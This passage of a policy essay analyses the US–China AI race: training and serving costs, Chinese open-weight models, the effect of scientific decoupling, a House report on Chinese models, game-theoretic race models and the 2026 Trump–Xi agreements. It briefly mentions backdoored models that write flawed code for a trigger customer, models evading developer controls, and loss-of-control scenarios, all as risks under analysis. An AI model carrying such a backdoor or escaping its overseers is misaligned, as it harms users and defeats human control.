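A follower needs less money than a leader partly because it can skip the leader's failed experiments. Suppose a leader tries ten new training methods at $100 million each, finds one that works, and spends another $100 million on the final model, for a total of $1.1 billion. A follower that learns which method worked can spend $100 million repeating that experiment and $100 million on its own model. It gets a similar result for 18% of the cost, but it has not found the next method. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are reasonable, since OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024.

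Chinese developers therefore can't expect to take the lead on the budgets that let them keep up. As they approach the frontier, they have fewer proven methods to copy and must pay for more failed experiments of their own. So far Chinese models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Stanford HAI writes that the two countries have "traded the lead" several times since early 2025, but it relies on user votes, where the order depends on a few points. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

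Lambert says the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up" (Interconnects). He is also surprised that America's advantage in compute had not widened the gap by mid-2026. This is a fair argument against treating money as decisive, because American developers should have been further ahead by then if extra compute produced a proportionate lead.

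### Running models for many users

A company with ten times as many users needs roughly ten times as many chips to serve them. Large models also need a lot of hardware to serve even one user. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Good engineering lowers this cost. DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation, so the same chips can serve more people. But American companies can adopt the technique too, and they own nearly eight times as much computing power. Clever training methods don't help a company that lacks the chips to serve its customers.

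Open weights help China get around the shortage, because foreign companies can run Chinese models on their own machines. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese models' share of the text businesses process rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, by a count that @IT reports. Open weights spread Chinese technology without using Chinese chips, but they bring in little money. Closed models received 96% of customers' spending on the marketplace between May and September 2025, before most of that growth.

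Serving users may also become important to model quality. Lambert expects closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback, which works best for a company that handles millions of conversations on its own machines. A developer short of chips would then collect less feedback and earn less revenue to pay for its next model.

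## Scientific and commercial exchange between the two countries

Chinese developers stay close to the frontier on much smaller budgets partly because knowledge crosses borders. Cooperation between the two countries can mean exchange of research, people, models and goods, or it can mean agreements between governments to limit the race. Exchange needs no treaty, and much of it continues while both governments try to restrict it. The usual argument for more exchange is that it would speed up AI development, because anyone can freely reuse an idea, separate national research efforts duplicate work, and a larger market repays a larger investment.

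### Ideas, duplicated work and markets

If a laboratory in Hangzhou finds a way to train a model with half the compute, a laboratory in California that reads about the method can save just as much, and the Hangzhou laboratory loses only its lead.

But countries that share research may also spend less on it. Suppose each country spends $100 billion a year on research when it works alone, and would spend only $60 billion if it could use the other's results. With full sharing, each could build on $120 billion of research, so both would advance faster than they would alone. If a quarter of that work were duplicated, they would have only $90 billion's worth, and both would do better working alone. Rivalry has probably added only a modest amount to American AI investment, though, so a drop this large goes well beyond what the evidence supports.

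Exchange can help the two countries avoid duplicating research, but it can also lead researchers in both to follow the same fashion. Suppose ten methods might solve a problem, only one of them works, and each country can test five a year. If the countries divide the list between them, they find the answer within the year. If each picks five at random without telling the other, they have a 75% chance of finding it. If both test the same five, the chance falls to 50%. Different circumstances can also lead the countries to work on different methods. Chinese developers who were short of chips looked hard for ways to save compute and memory, which American companies had less reason to do.

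The argument that a larger market encourages investment in AI depends on which companies earn the revenue. If an improvement costs $1 billion and earns $5 per user, a company with 150 million users loses money on it, while one with 300 million makes a profit. Selling in both countries could give a company enough users to profit. But a shared market also brings more competitors, and a cheap foreign model can take away the revenue that would have paid for the improvement.

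A government that fears the other country's army may not care about the benefits of exchange. If exchange made American AI progress 5% faster and Chinese progress 15% faster, the world would get better AI sooner, but the American lead would shrink. CSIS accepts that reducing China's access to American research may be desirable for security regardless of its other effects, but wants policymakers to know the drawbacks.

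### The China Initiative as a test

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors had charged 162 people in 77 cases by the time the department ended the programme in 2022, according to a count cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). Only a small share of the cases involved charges of economic espionage. In many, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese jobs or income while receiving federal grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had begun similar inquiries in August 2018, which had involved at least 214 scientists by July 2021.

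Many scientists who faced no accusation also changed their behaviour. In a 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had cut short or suspended a joint project. Most of them wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. These interruptions give economists a useful test because they were caused by politics rather than a lack of results.

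*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect on researchers in China, and *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied life scientists in the United States. Flynn and colleagues studied both countries, taking 2016 as their starting point because Donald Trump's first presidential campaign targeted China that year.

All three teams compared how outcomes changed over time for scientists affected by the tensions and for similar scientists who were less affected. Suppose Chinese researchers with American co-authors go from 65 citations a year to 75, while those with European co-authors go from 65 to 79. The estimated effect is a loss of 4 citations a year, or 6%, even though citations rose in both groups.

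| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Years | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 2013–2021 | Papers −1%, citations −6%, papers in top journals −9% |
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 life scientists in the US with co-authors in China | 78,086 with co-authors in other foreign countries | 2015–2021 | Papers −2%, citations −10% |
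| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese scientists in the US | Similar scientists of other ethnicities | 2013–2019 | Papers −2% to −6% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Scientists in China who built mainly on American research | Similar scientists who built mainly on British research | 2013–2019 | No significant change in papers |

Researchers in China published about as much as before, but their work had less influence. They replaced their American co-authors with others, who on average had weaker citation records. If one of a paper's four authors drops out and the rest can manage without them, the loss should be at most a quarter of a paper. Aghion and colleagues measured a loss four times the Americans' share of the work, roughly what one would expect if the whole paper had never appeared.

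The most-cited third of Chinese researchers lost about 16 citations a year each and the middle third lost about 3, while the least-cited third published no fewer papers. Researchers whose American co-authors usually led the project, a role often held by the last-named author in many sciences, published 23% fewer papers in top journals. Those whose American co-authors played supporting roles had almost no decline.

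China's loss as a country is much harder to estimate. Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the Initiative, China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They assume that all Chinese researchers were affected in the same proportion as the group that relied most on Americans, which is probably too pessimistic. The loss they measured in that group was 355 top-journal papers a year, or about 1% of China's total. They acknowledge that a similar 2024 study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

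### What American science lost

American scientists who worked with China published 5.9 papers a year, against 3.0 in the comparison group, so Jia and colleagues adjusted for earlier output. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields with more US–China collaboration. It was no larger at universities where the press had reported an investigation, which suggests that general fear did more damage than the investigations.

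Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory. Others could legally have kept working with China but worried that a paperwork mistake would lead to an investigation. Some had depended on equipment in Chinese laboratories, or had found their best students through Chinese partners. The study can't show whether the affected scientists' later papers were worse or whether other researchers had become reluctant to cite them.

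Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 7% more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students also became 15% less likely to begin a doctorate there and more likely to choose another English-speaking country.

After 2016, the share of Chinese papers' references that went to American work fell by about 6.5% compared with the share that went to British work, and by 10% for recent papers. But American scientists kept citing Chinese research as much as before.

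China probably lost more in total, because more of its research depended on the partnership. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China worked with Americans, while 99,000 in the United States worked with Chinese colleagues. This gives some support to people who want restrictions to slow a rival. But China's output of top papers kept rising quickly, so the United States weakened its own science for a small relative gain. Neither Aghion and colleagues nor Flynn and colleagues found that either country benefited.

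### How much of this applies to AI

These results probably hold for AI in direction, but the size of the effects may differ. Computer science is only one of the 16 fields that Aghion and colleagues studied, and Jia and colleagues left it out. Losing a co-author may matter less in AI than in the life sciences, where researchers share samples, patients and expensive equipment, because an AI researcher can still read the other country's papers online the day they appear.

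Chinese researchers lost the most in fields that Americans dominated, such as materials science and chemical engineering, because they couldn't find equally good partners elsewhere. But in AI, more elite researchers now work in China than in the United States, so a Chinese researcher who loses an American co-author can probably find a good replacement in Beijing. Americans who lose Chinese partners may suffer more than the older data suggest.

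However, AI also depends on engineering know-how that papers leave out and people learn by working together. None of the three studies covers companies, which build nearly all frontier models and rarely write papers with foreign competitors. Losing university partnerships would therefore slow frontier AI mostly indirectly, through its effect on the methods academics invent and the students they train.

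### Joint papers and the NeurIPS dispute

American and Chinese researchers still write many papers together, but the partnership has stopped growing. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reports in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that joint research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, though the United States is still China's largest partner. Aghion and colleagues found that Americans' share of the authorship of Chinese papers in top journals fell from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021, while Europeans' share held steady at 6%. Growth has also slowed in AI, where the number of joint US–China papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but rose by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, according to the 2023 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index.

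Both governments have become less keen on joint research. China's 2016–2020 five-year plan had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have had none. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, cautions that this doesn't mean Beijing has lost interest. Britta Glennon, who co-wrote *Building a Wall Around Science*, told R&D World that losing a collaborator permanently hurts a scientist's productivity.

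In March 2026 a legal mistake nearly split NeurIPS, the best-known AI conference. The foundation that runs it is in California and has to obey American sanctions law, which treats peer review and publishing as services. On 23 March the foundation published a handbook that linked to a broad government database of organisations under sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database included Megvii and CloudWalk, two Chinese AI companies. Americans may not invest in these companies but may provide them with services, so the law didn't require the conference to exclude them.

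On 25 March, the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its recommended list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. That threat is serious because Chinese universities use the list to judge students and staff. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official federation of scientific societies, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS. It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers in its own evaluations.

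The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) said the link covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars only "Specially Designated Nationals", whose assets the United States has blocked, and anyone the foundation reasonably believes is affiliated with them. Global Times counts 873 Chinese organisations in that category, so the rule still shuts out some Chinese researchers, as American law did before the dispute.

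The Wire China reported in April that the fallout was continuing. But official disapproval may have little effect on where Chinese researchers submit papers, because each of them benefits from publishing at a famous conference. Chinese authors submitted the most papers to IJCAI, another large AI conference, in 2026, even though the China Computer Federation had lowered its ranking. Visa problems did more than the lower ranking to keep them from attending, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

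### Chinese models in American companies

American companies can use Chinese research through open-weight models without anyone's agreement. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through the marketplace OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure probably overstates these models' share of all American use, since OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

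Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company uses them over the internet. At that extreme, a company that processes 10 billion tokens a month would pay $100,000 for an American model at $10 per million tokens and about $3,300 for a Chinese one. A company that downloads a model and runs it itself has to pay for the chips.

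American companies also value being able to modify the models. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support and told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, so it got a strong starting point without paying to train one. If Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot are right, some of what Anthropic taught Claude may have come back to the United States through Cursor.

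This exchange speeds up companies that build products on AI models. It could slow the American companies that develop them, because they lose revenue that would fund new models whenever a customer switches to a cheap Chinese one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on American use of Chinese AI models after a seven-month investigation. In a July letter released by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they had accepted that American companies choose Chinese models for sensible reasons such as cost, performance and customisation. The November report makes 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen want to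 ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Other private companies could keep using them.

The security risk depends on how a company uses a model. If it uses Moonshot's online service, its data goes to a Chinese company. If it runs the downloaded weights itself, it keeps its data, but the model might still contain hidden behaviour, such as writing flawed code when a request mentions a particular customer. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss this. Uren finds this part of the report vague because the same is true of any AI model. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files for tampering. The file checks can show that nobody has altered a model since its release, but not that the original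 was safe.

Uren thinks dependence is the bigger danger, because good, cheap Chinese models could leave American developers unable to compete. The chairmen accuse Beijing of seeking that dependence. To counter it, they mainly propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren also favours building up American alternatives. If the programme worked, it would give companies a reason to switch to American models without a ban on Chinese ones.

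Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also has a commercial reason to replace the Chinese model Kimi, because it develops the Grok models. Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships when the Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and their successors will decide whether to take up the recommendations.

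## Agreements to limit the race

Governments can also cooperate by agreeing to hold back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear weapons. The argument for doing this in AI is that competition makes developers careless with systems that could do great harm. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers analyse the problem with race models, games in which rivals choose between speed and caution. In these models, an agreement can hold if both governments think an uncontrolled system would be very dangerous and each expects the other to keep its word.

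### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

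Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but increases its risk if it wins. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. If nobody knows how capable anyone is, each team chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2.

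If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. At that level the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to cut further. A team that leads a bitter rival by 0.3 therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one that leads by 1 can take every precaution. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
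|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More competing teams and more hostility between them make disaster more likely. So does knowledge of teams' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak or only just ahead has a reason to take risks. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

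The race between the United States and China is close to the case in the last column, because public tests rank both countries' AI models within weeks of release. The percentages aren't forecasts, because the race model assumes a single winner and treats every precaution as lost speed. In practice, customers pay for reliable systems, which rewards some caution.

### A game for two countries

A simpler game shows why agreements are hard to keep. Two countries each choose either to race or to pace, which means developing AI slowly enough to test it properly. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

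| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China paces, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have had 3 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can rely much on the other's promise to pace, because each would gain by breaking its own.

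But an uncontrolled system would also harm the country that built it. If this lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, pacing becomes the best response to a rival that paces (3 against 2), while racing remains the best response to a rival that races (1 against 0). Once both countries pace, or both race, neither gains by switching alone. This game is called a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

If the United States thinks China will pace with probability q, it expects 3q from pacing and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should pace if q is above 50%. If the payoff for pacing while China races were −2 instead of 0, q would have to exceed 75%. Fear of losing doesn't rule out an agreement, but it makes each side demand more assurance that the other will pace.

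Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general rule for telling the two games apart. The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of getting there first. Both countries bear a cost c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

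(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose being first is worth 10 to a country, being second is worth 4, and a country that slows down while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the shared cost of racing is 1, accelerating is always the better choice. If it is 2, pacing together is stable, because a country that accelerated alone would lose more than it gained.

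Commercial returns make restraint harder. In a second version of the model, which runs over many rounds, countries also earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10% each year, they can expect about nine years of these returns. A country that races alone and earns 0.1 more each year than it would by pacing gains an extra 0.9 in total, so pacing is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 2.1 instead of 1.2. This version is more realistic because faster development currently earns AI companies more.

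*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how likely disaster must be before restraint makes sense. The threshold is W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad disaster is. It is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal. One reader objected that individual leaders might put a very high value on winning if they expected superintelligence to keep them alive indefinitely.

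*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country may be ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable, a joint pause is stable in this model once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above roughly nine times, each country would pause whatever the other did.

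If one country has an 88% chance of winning and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the result is that the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing. American critics of a pause fear this outcome. The laggard keeps racing even though both countries judge the danger to be the same, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes risks.

### The case that racing defeats itself

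People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

One reason to limit the race is the risk of war. A government that expects its rival to gain the power to disable its nuclear weapons has reason to attack the rival's data centres first. Secrecy doesn't solve this problem, because if spies can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the other side has more reason to use force. A second reason is that developers could lose control of the technology. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would be just as dangerous to its maker, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. The third is that the few people in charge of such a system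 could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might not protect democracy.

Mutual restraint is therefore worth a great deal to both sides. Katzke and Futerman set its value at 10 instead of 3. With the other payoffs in the trust dilemma unchanged, restraint is the better choice for each country if it is more than about 11% confident that the other will also hold back.

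This argument is a strong reply to anyone who holds both beliefs, but few officials clearly do. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American policymakers want a general technological lead, not a crash programme to build superintelligence. A government that expects gradual gains from AI has less reason to fear sudden defeat and less reason to accept limits.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threats could produce restraint. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would hack or physically attack the project, and knowing this, no country would make the attempt. The paper points out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early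 1960s.

In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone, as the danger of losing control does, and it requires no treaty or trust. If a side racing alone expects its rival to wreck its project half the time, and a wrecked project is worth nothing, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.

It is far from certain that a rival would believe a threat to sabotage its AI projects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks could stop such a project, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres. They add that a government might still take the risk if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat is therefore least credible early on, when sabotage would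 be safest, and becomes more credible as the consequences of a mistake grow worse.

### Whether anyone could check

Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets as well. Limits work best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which are visible from space.

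Satellite images can show data centers but not what the chips inside are doing. Developers can use the same servers to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Pretraining probably now uses only a small share of the leading American developers' compute, so a limit on large pretraining runs wouldn't affect most of their work. To check compliance, inspectors would need access to the machines, or chips that report their own use, and both governments would worry about what else that revealed.

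Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on compute, so a cap would have to tighten every year to keep its effect. If developers keep getting 2.5 times as much out of the same chips each year, a fixed cap would allow almost 100 times as much effective compute after five years (2.5^5 ≈ 98). Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence.

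Checks on an agreement don't have to be perfect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, detection can make restraint the better choice. Suppose a country that restrains itself along with its rival earns 15 over five years. A cheat earns 4 a year until its rival notices and 1 a year afterwards, for a total of 8 if the rival notices after one year, 14 after three and 17 after four. In this example, inspectors who catch a cheat within three years are good enough. This reasoning fails if the cheat reaches superintelligence before anyone notices, because its rival then has no later round in which to punish it. Slow inspections may therefore be adequate only while superintelligence is far away.

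### Companies and third countries

Most models of the race treat each country as a single player, but at least five American companies are trying to build the best AI, and Chinese developers compete with one another too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two bitter rivals to five raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80% when no competitor knows its own capability or anyone else's. Companies would keep competing under a treaty that bound only governments.

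Although governments can't make rules for each other, they can make them for companies at home. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could force a developer to withdraw its best models within days, and Beijing has at least as much power over Chinese firms. It is uncertain whether either government would use that power to slow its own companies down.

Third countries are a smaller problem for now, because few have enough chips and the Gulf states that could afford more depend on American export licences. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which nuclear powers controlled partly to keep it from smaller states and terrorists. The US and China could control chips in the same way while remaining rivals. These controls would become less effective as better methods reduced the number of chips needed, and neither government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded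 it.

### Using a lead for safety

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race because AI is dangerous. He reasoned that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, which gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support.

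Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China to stand by while America builds a decisive weapon, and that it requires an American government that would use its lead to make AI safer. They quote Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find little sign that his administration cares whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

The US lead may also be too short. Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind, so using half of the lead to slow down would give between six weeks and five months. Chip controls may lengthen the lead, but they also increase the hostility that makes rivals take risks.

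Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public statements of such a goal from Beijing, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, but a company's plan doesn't show that Beijing shares the goal. If Beijing isn't racing, China would give up less by agreeing to limits, and the United States would find it harder to justify racing ahead.

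### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing on 14 and 15 May, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the summit as a whole produced few major new deals.

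Chinese commentators saw the next summit as a sign of American weakness. They argued that Washington wanted AI on the agenda because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026).

The Washington summit ended on 25 September with an agreement on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the talks aren't necessarily about superintelligence in the stricter sense. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but continued to use "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

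Xi said the two leaders had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House announcement committed the countries to setting up the channel but did not define an incident or specify who would answer a call. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers might qualify, but so might a model that evades its developer's controls without affecting the other country. Governments would find the second kind much harder to report, because doing so would reveal a weakness in their own companies.

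Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

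The same day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He told CNBC that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement seems to extend that principle to conventional warfare.

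*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes takes part in the decision but may not really be making it. It is also unclear whether a small strike or a cyberattack counts as a major operation, and neither army is likely to let the other inspect its command software. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

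### Proposals to pace development

Some of the strongest calls for limits come from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk.

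Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

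He also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues in the meantime, and competitors keep working.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. This can happen through rules that impose fixed costs. A mandatory safety audit that costs $20 million would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one, so it would protect large developers, including Anthropic, from small ones.

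The criticism has some merit but doesn't settle whether the rules are needed. Amodei's law would apply to frontier developers, not to every start-up, and a waiting period most affects the company with the strongest new model, which is often Anthropic. The employees who signed the July letter have less to gain from keeping competitors out than their companies do. Companies that warn of a Chinese lead also have commercial motives, since they are usually asking for lighter regulation or government contracts.

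A more serious difficulty is that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. This autumn, by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only two to three months behind. A wait of 60 to 90 days in America alone could use up that lead, though the actual loss would be smaller because companies could keep working with their older models. The case for such rules is therefore much stronger if China adopts similar ones.

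### What Chinese official sources say about the danger

Restraint depends on how dangerous both governments think AI is, so it matters what Beijing publishes about the risks. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier that month China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

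These statements make it harder to argue that Beijing ignores the danger. But they are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. An essay in a party journal also doesn't commit the ministries that fund AI to anything. A Chinese rule that delayed a model from Moonshot or Alibaba on safety grounds would be stronger evidence, particularly if the model might have overtaken its American competitors.

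### What each kind of agreement would change

| Agreement | Spending on AI | Speed of development | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for incidents | No change | No change | Fewer accidents turn into crises |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Almost no change | Slows some weapons, not frontier models | Less chance that machines start or widen a war |
| Joint safety research | Slightly more for safety | Little change | Less chance of losing control |
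| Tests and waiting periods | Small extra cost | Slower by days or months | Lower if a failed test can stop a model |
| Limit on compute for training | Lower for training, but not for serving customers | Clearly slower | Lower until better methods get round the limit |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Much lower if investors expect it to last | Stops the most advanced work | Lowest, but with the greatest reward for cheating |

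The 2026 agreements belong in the first two rows. They could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but they give companies no reason to spend less or slow down. They may even help the race continue, since governments that feel safer from accidents face less pressure to limit it.

Joint safety research looks like the easiest next step. Rendall and colleagues argue that it could succeed even if every other kind of agreement failed, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. It also needs little inspection. However, some safety methods also make models more useful, so a government might see shared research as help for its rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose a course that needs no agreement. They advise Washington to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare for whatever advanced AI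 brings, without trying to win the race or slow it.

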